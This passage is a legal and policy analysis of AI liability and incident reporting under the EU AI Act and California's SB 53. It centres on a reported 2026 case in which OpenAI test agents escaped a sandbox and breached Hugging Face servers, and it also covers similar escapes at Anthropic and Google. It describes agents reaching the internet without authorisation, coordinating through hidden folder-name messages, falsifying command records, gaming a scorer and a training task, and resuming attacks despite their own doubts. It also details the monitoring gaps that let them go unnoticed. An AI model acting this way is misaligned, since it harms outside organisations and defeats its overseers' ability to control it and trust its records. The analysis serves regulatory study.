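California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a different approach when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the state can sue without having been the victim of the hack. It focuses on OpenAI's own decisions and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. His announcement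 of the case, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), also accused OpenAI of misleading the public. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Both California suits are at an early stage. Even if the plaintiffs win, the rulings may not help much in cases where one company makes the model and another deploys it, because OpenAI both made the model and ran the test environment. If the laboratory's model had broken into another company through the Munich firm's agent, the laboratory could have blamed the permissions the firm gave the agent.

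### Responsibility upstream or downstream

The case for holding the laboratory responsible is that, as with a model that resists shutdown, it is better placed than the firm to find the cause of a fault and can correct it for every customer at once. If it does not, thousands of firms have to discover the problem separately, and some will do so only after an accident. The laboratory is also more likely to be able to pay for the damage.

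Downstream companies know the context in which they use a model. The laboratory cannot tell that a particular email account belongs to a personnel department, that a French rejection letter has gone to the wrong person or that recruiters in Lyon have stopped reading the reports. CERRE (2025) argues that agentic AI moves much of the risk to deployment choices. If the laboratory had to answer for those choices, it might monitor its customers' work closely, refuse to serve recruitment firms or raise prices for small ones, and the firms would have less reason to restrict their agents.

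Several scholarly proposals try to divide responsibility according to what each party could have done. The journal article *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and builds on four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. For the excessive permissions, the principles point clearly to the Munich firm, which controlled the email account and could easily foresee its misuse. They are less decisive for the model's tendency. The laboratory was most capable of removing it, but the firm controlled the agent's access, both could have foreseen trouble, and all three companies benefited from the agent. A court would need a way to rank the principles when they conflict.

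Schnurr, in *Rules for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act*, wants responsibility to follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". This is sensible, but which company is best placed can depend on whether the business building on a model knows about a tendency that needs managing. If it does, it is best placed to act, because a software lock costs much less than retraining the model. If the supplier conceals the tendency, the business may not know that it needs the lock. Such a rule therefore works only if suppliers must disclose their test results, including those that might drive customers away.

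For the Lyon incident, it makes sense to start with the Munich firm, which chose the model, set the permissions and sold the agent as suitable for recruitment. The laboratory should bear much of the cost if it knew of the tendency and kept quiet, as should the chain if it ignored its own recruiters. But the firm's contract with the laboratory may prevent it from recovering the laboratory's full share. If the laboratory's standard terms limit compensation to the fees of the past twelve months, a firm that paid €40,000 for access in that time could recover no more than that, however much it owed the chain.

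## Models used inside the developer: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally, so the incident also raises the question of whether the law covers models that never reach a customer.

Three detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. The shortest, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), summarises the company's longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The third, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

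### A test of hacking skills

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, to decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It relied on a sandbox to contain the agents. They had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted internally.

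Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers commercially. The other was a research model of similar scale that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

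Some tasks may have been impossible. The 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to look for a way around it.

### Five days outside the sandbox

On 8 July, agents found a way to make Artifactory send internet requests for them. They also began leaving each other messages in folder names. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

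On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and posted them for the other agents. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown weaknesses in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of the company's production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of connected machines. About 700 agents joined the attack.

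The accounts differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI says a primary driver was cheating by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a second check would reject flags obtained the wrong way. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

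Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were going too far. One stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

OpenAI could still shut these agents down once it knew what they were doing, but it had failed to direct them, and the Code of Practice also treats that failure as a loss of control. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" showing that today's models make loss of control possible.

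In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, the agents also falsified the record of a command they had run. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents were trying to deceive people, and the examples they found were small experiments intended to fool the automated scorer. Still, the same technique would be a problem for any oversight rule that relies on logs.

The outside investigation was partly independent. METR took no payment for the work, and OpenAI gave the researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But the three researchers had only six days on site, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and they acknowledge that they could not rule out that one of the models involved in the attack had misled them about the attack. OpenAI's safeguards and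 its handling of the incident were outside the investigation's scope, so the account of what the company missed comes mainly from OpenAI.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

Hugging Face discovered the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security software raised an alert about Artifactory credentials on 19 July. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them matched credentials it had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

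By then, OpenAI had missed or misjudged several warnings, according to the technical report:

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop |
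| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July |

OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate relies on hindsight, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the attack.

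Training may have encouraged the behaviour too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported this finding. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way. The training software recorded this as a success and rewarded the agent. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

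### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company has also restricted network access and is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

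Much of this resembles what the AI Act will require for the ranking tool in Lyon: people who can follow what the system is doing and have the authority to stop it. But the Act's oversight rules for deployers did not require OpenAI to do any of it.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Google

OpenAI had disclosed another escape the day before it announced the Hugging Face attack. It had paused an unreleased model because the model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing platform, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

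The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how three models gained access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but Irregular, a security company, had supplied a test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that it was still in a simulation and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models did not have to break out of the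 test environment. That is a fair description of the mistaken internet connection, but less so of Opus 4.7's decision to continue its attack.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during another of Irregular's tests, which Google confirmed only in September (TechSpot, *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, 2026). According to Sinkewicz's *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (2026), Gemini repeatedly guessed passwords in one case. It reportedly took no information, and Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) attributes the escape to an apparently faulty set-up. According to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Irregular regards the breaches in its tests at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one issue, which it reported to all four in late July.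 The Hugging Face attack was separate, because it began in OpenAI's own test environment.

Models can also cause problems when they are intentionally given internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have access.

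### Why the rules for deployers do not help

In the Hugging Face incident, there was no supermarket chain and no recruiter. OpenAI had developed the research model and was also its user.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the Act's definition of a deployer is broad enough to include a developer that uses its own system. But deployer status adds few duties here, because Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems and testing a model's hacking skills is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. Irregular might also count as a deployer if it ran Anthropic's or Google's models under its own authority, but its tests were not a high-risk use either.

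Article 26 relies partly on two organisations checking each other, since the deployer follows the provider's instructions and reports risks back to it. If the article had covered research tests, OpenAI would have been instructing itself and reporting risks to itself. OpenAI also had people who could have stopped the tests, but when they looked into the agents' activity on 27 June, they let it continue because they did not understand how serious it was.

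Any duty under the AI Act to prevent such an escape must therefore come from the rules for models with systemic risk. It is disputed whether those rules apply to a model its developer has never released.

### The argument that unreleased models are outside the Act

Article 2(1)(a) defines whom the Act covers. For AI systems, it includes providers that place a system on the market or "put it into service", which can mean supplying it for their own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, it refers only to placing them on the market. On a plain reading, a laboratory that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on the market, so it has no duties as a model provider.

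Article 3(63) supports this reading because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A research model that never reaches the market could therefore stay excluded permanently.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development *activity* that takes place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, so the accidental escape of OpenAI's agents probably doesn't count, even though they reached the real world.

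Article 2(6) excludes the systems and models themselves if they are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Unlike Article 2(8), it can continue to apply after staff start using the system. A model that both runs experiments and answers customers' emails does not qualify, because research is not its sole purpose.

### The argument that unreleased models can be covered

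The strongest opposing argument starts from recital 97. Under that recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", even if nobody outside the company has received it.

Pistillo finds this route the most persuasive. A model can do very little on its own, so a laboratory that wants it to write code or run experiments has to connect it to tools and give it permissions. In doing so, the laboratory builds an AI system. If it puts that system into service for its own use in the EU, the recital treats the model as being on the market.

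The recital also exempts a provider from the duties for models if it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are unaffected. This exception would be largely unnecessary if internal use never counted as placing a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models likewise list use for internal processes as an example of placing on the market.

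A bolder argument, which Pistillo considers weaker, is that a company makes a model available when it uses the model in its own business. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", which could be read to include such use. But this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and removes most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

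People also cite the Code of Practice, whose duties for signatories such as OpenAI cover a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. Signatories must therefore start safety work before release, but this doesn't decide which models the Act covers. Pistillo cautions that what a provider must do before releasing a covered model is a separate question from whether the Act covers a model the provider never releases.

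OpenAI's August report drew wider attention to whether the Act covers models that companies never release. In September, Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may, and that companies cannot assume "what stays in-house stays out of scope". She considers the question especially important for AI that develops new versions of itself, because companies often do this work internally.

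The main weakness in the case for coverage is its heavy reliance on a recital, which can help a court interpret "placing on the market" but cannot override the Act's articles. Companies that use models internally can point to three articles that mention research or development, while no article explicitly extends the Act to internal use.

### Both readings applied

Suppose the San Francisco laboratory has several models, all trained with enough compute for the EU to presume systemic risk. The table shows when the Article 55 duties would apply under each reading.

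| Model | If internal use does not count | If internal use can count |
|---|---|---|
| Never released, used only in experiments | No duties | Probably no duties |
| Never released, used to write the code for a paid product | No duties | Duties, if the laboratory uses it in the EU |
| Released after six months of internal use | Duties from release, including for risks that arose during development | Duties from the start of internal use, if in the EU |
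| Test version of a released model, with its filters off | Duties, unless the version counts as a separate model | Duties |

The experimental model was never released. It most resembles OpenAI's research model, which a few employees used for research and the company did not plan to sell. Article 3(63) therefore fits well, and Article 2(6) may fit too. Supporters of coverage could reply that OpenAI had connected the model to tools and run it as agents. But putting a system into service means using it for its intended purpose, and testing its abilities is hard to describe that way. Pistillo would also exclude testing that comes before internal deployment.

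The result could change if the laboratory uses the model for regular work. Suppose its engineers in Dublin use the model every day to write code for the laboratory's paid chatbot. The laboratory has then put a system into service in the EU, and the work is arguably essential to a product it sells, so the exception in recital 97 no longer applies.

A model that helps train its successor is a harder case, because the laboratory could call this scientific research even though the successor is a commercial product. OpenAI now plans to test even unreleased models that serve as "teachers for distillation", which are models whose outputs are used to train other models. A teacher model can pass on its faults to a product even if no customer uses the teacher itself.

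Where the model is used also matters. If only staff in San Francisco use it, the laboratory is not using it in the EU. Pistillo suggests that the rules could still apply through Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign providers of AI systems if people use the system's output in the EU. Whether a laboratory must check for loss of control could then depend on whether someone in its Dublin office opens a file that the model produced in California.

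Developers commonly have a model available internally before they release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months. If an agent based on a developer's model escapes in March and the developer plans to release the model in September, the developer must address the escape in its assessment before release. The duty to notify the Commission also starts before release, which makes it harder to argue that none of the Act applies until a model is on the market.

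But the laboratory might find the escape so alarming that it cancels the release and keeps the model for internal use. If the Act does not cover internal use, the laboratory would never have to complete the assessment. EU law would then impose the fewest requirements on models that their own developers consider unfit to sell. This is a good reason to interpret the Act broadly or amend it, though it does not prove that the current text covers such models.

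GPT-5.6 Sol is the nearest example of an internal version of a released model, because OpenAI tested it without the filters that protect the commercial version. Once a model is on the market, the exclusions for work *before* market placement no longer fit. The Code also requires the Model Report to describe versions that the company uses internally and how their safeguards differ.

The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as part of one model's lifecycle. Removing the filters for a test version therefore doesn't create a new model, which makes it difficult for a company to claim that the test version is a separate research model.

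The same guidance could also cover some models that companies describe as internal-only. On 19 July, a second unreleased OpenAI model regained administrator access to the company's systems, using material left by earlier agents. It belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, but its later training was different. If the two shared a pre-training run, EU law might treat them as versions of one model. The technical report describes the main research model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unclear whether those two models shared a pre-training run.

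EU law most clearly covers the model behind about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, while the model behind the other 95% may be outside the AI Act altogether.

### California's rules on internal use

California's SB 53 avoids most of this dispute because it applies once a company starts training a large enough model, whether or not the company releases it. OpenAI could not escape the law by showing that it never meant to sell the research model. It could still argue that training the model took fewer operations than the law's threshold of 10^26. OpenAI's technical report does not say how many operations the training took.

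*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says that a large developer's published framework must cover internal use, including risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The framework must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it uses a model extensively in-house. The New York and Illinois laws will also require frameworks to cover internal use.

These provisions suit the OpenAI incident much better than Article 26 does. The agents circumvented the sandbox, used an unauthorised channel to communicate and falsified parts of their own records. But SB 53 lets each company choose its safeguards. OpenAI could have written a framework that committed it to monitoring written reasoning during coding work but did not mention hacking tests. That framework could have described its practice accurately and left the same gap.

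A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months unless the company specifies "another reasonable schedule" in writing, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. California can therefore receive information about a model that will never have an EU Model Report, which a company prepares for a model it is placing on the market.

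The final law makes these summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests, as CalMatters notes. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal models, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how agents got out of a sandbox could help others do the same. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether a company's summary was candid.

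If OpenAI followed the three-month schedule, its summary for April to June would have covered the weeks when agents set up their first message board, got onto the internet and took administrator control of Artifactory. The state might still have learned nothing about these events. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so if the company had not assessed those training runs, it had nothing to summarise. The team that noticed the message board in May failed to get its importance across to the people who later handled the outage, and whoever wrote the summary may not have known about the board either. Even a well-informed writer could have decided that agents looking for missing files posed no catastrophic risk.

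Little is publicly known about how the duty has worked in its first year. Developers can submit the summaries confidentially through a Cal OES portal, but outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI filed one for spring 2026 or what it contained. The state's separate form for critical safety incidents includes a question about whether internal use was involved, according to Mayer Brown (2025). From January 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised annual reports about those incidents, but the law does not require a similar public report on the internal-use summaries.

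## Reporting one incident under several sets of rules

By 20 July 2026, OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether the AI Act required this. Whether the incident had to be reported depends on the set of rules, because each defines a reportable incident differently.

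### Incidents involving high-risk systems

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
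- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined and that industry has criticised them. For example, the definition sets no threshold for "serious" harm to property.

Suppose the supermarket chain in Lyon discovers in 2028 that its ranking tool has been marking down applicants with North African names. EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in hiring, so this is probably a serious incident. Under Article 26(5), as reproduced by the European Commission, the chain must immediately inform the Munich firm, and then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it can't reach the firm, the provider's reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the chain instead. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines "immediately" as within 24 hours.

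The firm must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred as soon as it establishes that the tool caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) gives the outer limits as 15 days in general, 10 days for a death and two days for the most urgent cases. Those include disruption of critical infrastructure and "widespread infringement", which could cover a tool that discriminates against applicants in several member states. The 15 days can start when the chain becomes aware of the incident, so if the chain spends a week discussing it internally, the firm may have only eight days left.

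The firm would not be exempt from reporting just because a recruiter approved every rejection. According to Latham & Watkins, an indirect causal link is enough under the draft guidance, for instance when an AI system gives a wrong medical analysis and the patient is harmed only after a later clinical decision. The firm may send an incomplete first report and add to it later.

None of these duties applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because the test was not a high-risk use and the rules had not yet started to apply. Hugging Face may have had duties under data protection or cybersecurity law as the victim of a break-in, but those would be the same if the attackers had been human.

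### Incidents involving models with systemic risk

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

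The Act sets no number of days for these reports, but the Code of Practice does. Its deadlines largely match those for high-risk systems, with an added category for cybersecurity:

| Type of harm | High-risk system | Model covered by the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
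| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether by a thief or by the model itself. The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company needs only a reasonably likely suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

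If OpenAI, a signatory, became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July.

It is less clear that the Act alone required a report. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the attack caused none of the harms listed in Article 3(49), so it arguably does not meet the definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

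Both positions are defensible. The case for reporting is strong if the Code's cybersecurity category applies. It is much weaker under Article 3(49) alone, because OpenAI could argue that copying private code and entering 41 servers did no serious harm to property. A company that had refused to sign the Code, such as Meta, could make that argument more easily. OpenAI also could not easily rely on the dispute over unreleased models alone, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was already on the market.

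Filing a report did not settle the matter for OpenAI. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the company's disclosure insufficient.

### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
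- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports to the state, so Hugging Face could have done so, although Cal OES does not have to review them.

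The first three kinds clearly do not fit the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the $1 billion needed for a catastrophic risk. The agents escaped OpenAI's control, but California requires loss of control to be reported only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

The deception clause is harder to rule out because it does not require an injury. In the attack, some agents falsified command records and used a communication channel that OpenAI had not authorised. The clause excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exclusion, a laboratory that tested whether its model would fool a monitor might have to report every test in which it did, which would discourage such testing. But ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so on a literal reading the exclusion does not apply.

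OpenAI's better defence is that, in the outside investigators' view, the falsified records were aimed at an automated scorer, not at people. SB 53 does not specify whether fooling a scorer counts as subverting a developer's "controls or monitoring". Even if it does, the state would have to find that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The officials' conclusion is therefore reasonable, but the law's wording did not require it.

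In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The next month, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

### Other US rules and the people affected

From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. Fischer and Presta note that both states use essentially the same definition as California and that no breakout so far has clearly met it. If the definition did not cover the Hugging Face attack, the shorter deadline would not have helped.

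No federal law clearly requires developers to report such escapes. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it appointed Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The day after that appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

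| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Was the Hugging Face attack reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems: deployers | The deployer | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Immediately | No |
| EU high-risk systems: providers | The provider | The market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| EU models with systemic risk | The model's provider | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes under the Code; doubtful under Article 3(49) alone |
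| California | The frontier developer | Cal OES, or another appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No, according to state officials |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | The frontier developer | A state agency | 72 hours | Probably not, if the laws had been in force |

None of these rules requires the developer to notify the organisation its model attacked, so a developer could report an incident to authorities in Brussels or Sacramento without the operators of the breached system learning what to fix. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

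### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the Hugging Face case show why Bastians and Herbosch are worried about future incidents.

Suppose the agents had taken control of Artifactory and reached the internet but had not attacked anyone outside OpenAI. Under the Code, a takeover of the company's own systems could still be a serious cybersecurity breach, and it would clearly be one if a model had copied its weights out. But OpenAI would have been the only organisation that knew about the breach, and would have decided for itself whether it was serious. In the real case, Hugging Face discovered the attack and disclosed it first. California's deception clause would apply the same way with or without an outside victim.

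Suppose the agents had logged in to Hugging Face with the exposed credentials, looked at a few files and left without copying or changing anything. Article 3(49) would not cover this unless the intrusion itself infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Code might cover it, depending on whether unauthorised access is "serious" when it does no damage.

Similar cases have already had different outcomes. OpenAI filed an EU report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although they stole nothing and nobody had shown measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that nobody had explained which obligation the report fell under, and that an incident without a concrete consequence has no obvious deadline. But OpenAI had not formally reported another security incident, "RubyGems", when a Commission spokesperson spoke to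 Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

In an even milder case at Anthropic, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer reports that it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic told the government anyway, though this kind of mistake would be hard to fit into either the EU's list of harms or California's four kinds of incident.

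Finally, suppose OpenAI had stopped its tests on 27 June, when a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Those facts alone would have involved no harm under Article 3(49) and probably no serious breach under the Code. The Code does not require companies to separately report near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. However, a report on a serious incident may have to include data on related near misses. According to Samwald and colleagues, signatories must also take near misses into account when they identify risks, and a near miss can be a reason to reassess their safety framework.

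In this last case, California could be stricter than the EU. If staff had also caught an agent falsifying its activity log to hide the scanning from them, the deception clause might have applied even though the agent never escaped. OpenAI would then have had to report the attempt if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Scanning without deception would not be enough to trigger the clause.

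These examples support Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion. They also show an awkward effect of basing rules on harm, since a developer with good monitoring may have less to report than one that notices what its agents are doing only after they have broken into another company.

### Incidents a deployer cannot recognise

Companies that use AI may also see harm without being able to tell whether a model caused it by getting round its controls. The recruitment agent in Lyon, for example, sent out rejections and recorded approvals the recruiter had never given. The recruiter does not know whether the model invented the approvals, the Munich firm's software wrote them by mistake, or someone used her account.

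To find out, the supermarket chain would need the mail server's records, the instructions the firm gave the agent and perhaps the model's written reasoning. But the chain has to keep only the logs it controls. If the agent runs on the firm's servers, the chain may have little more than the sent emails and the agent's report, which could be false.

The chain might therefore report a software fault, or conclude that it has no serious incident to report. If the firm files a report, the national authority must pass it to the Commission, but the report may describe only wrongful rejections. The AI Office could miss the more important fact that a model used by thousands of other businesses had falsified a record of human approval.

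The Code addresses part of this problem. Samwald and colleagues warn that relevant information is often dispersed and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident. Signatories therefore need to collect this information beforehand and make reporting problems easier for downstream companies and users. These commitments bind the laboratory but give the supermarket chain no right to see the laboratory's logs.

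An openly available model may have no laboratory monitoring its use. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. A supermarket chain that ran such a model on its own servers could keep complete logs, but might not have anyone who could recognise dangerous behaviour in them.

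### The case for reporting near misses

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, including near misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, different people at OpenAI saw different warning signs. A duty to report even one of them could have led someone to investigate how they were connected.

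Reports could also help other developers. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, but the security company Irregular did not tell all four affected laboratories about the problem in its tests until late July. If an authority had received an early report and circulated a warning, the other laboratories could have checked whether their supposedly isolated tests had internet access. This would have worked only if someone had noticed the break-ins at the time, so GovAI's proposals on preserving data and identifying agents also matter.

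Other safety-critical industries already collect reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from such industries to compare mandatory reporting above set thresholds with voluntary reporting, and reporting to regulators with reporting to other agencies. In US aviation, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and can avoid some penalties for unintentional violations by reporting promptly. A pilot usually knows when two planes have come too close, but an AI developer may have to read thousands of transcripts to discover that an agent almost escaped.

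Regulators could quickly receive more reports than they can handle. Suppose a developer's agents perform five million tasks a day and its monitoring flags one in 10,000. That is 500 alerts a day, or more than 180,000 a year from one company, and many would be false alarms. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, emphasises getting "actionable information" to the right people. That would be difficult if regulators received every alert.

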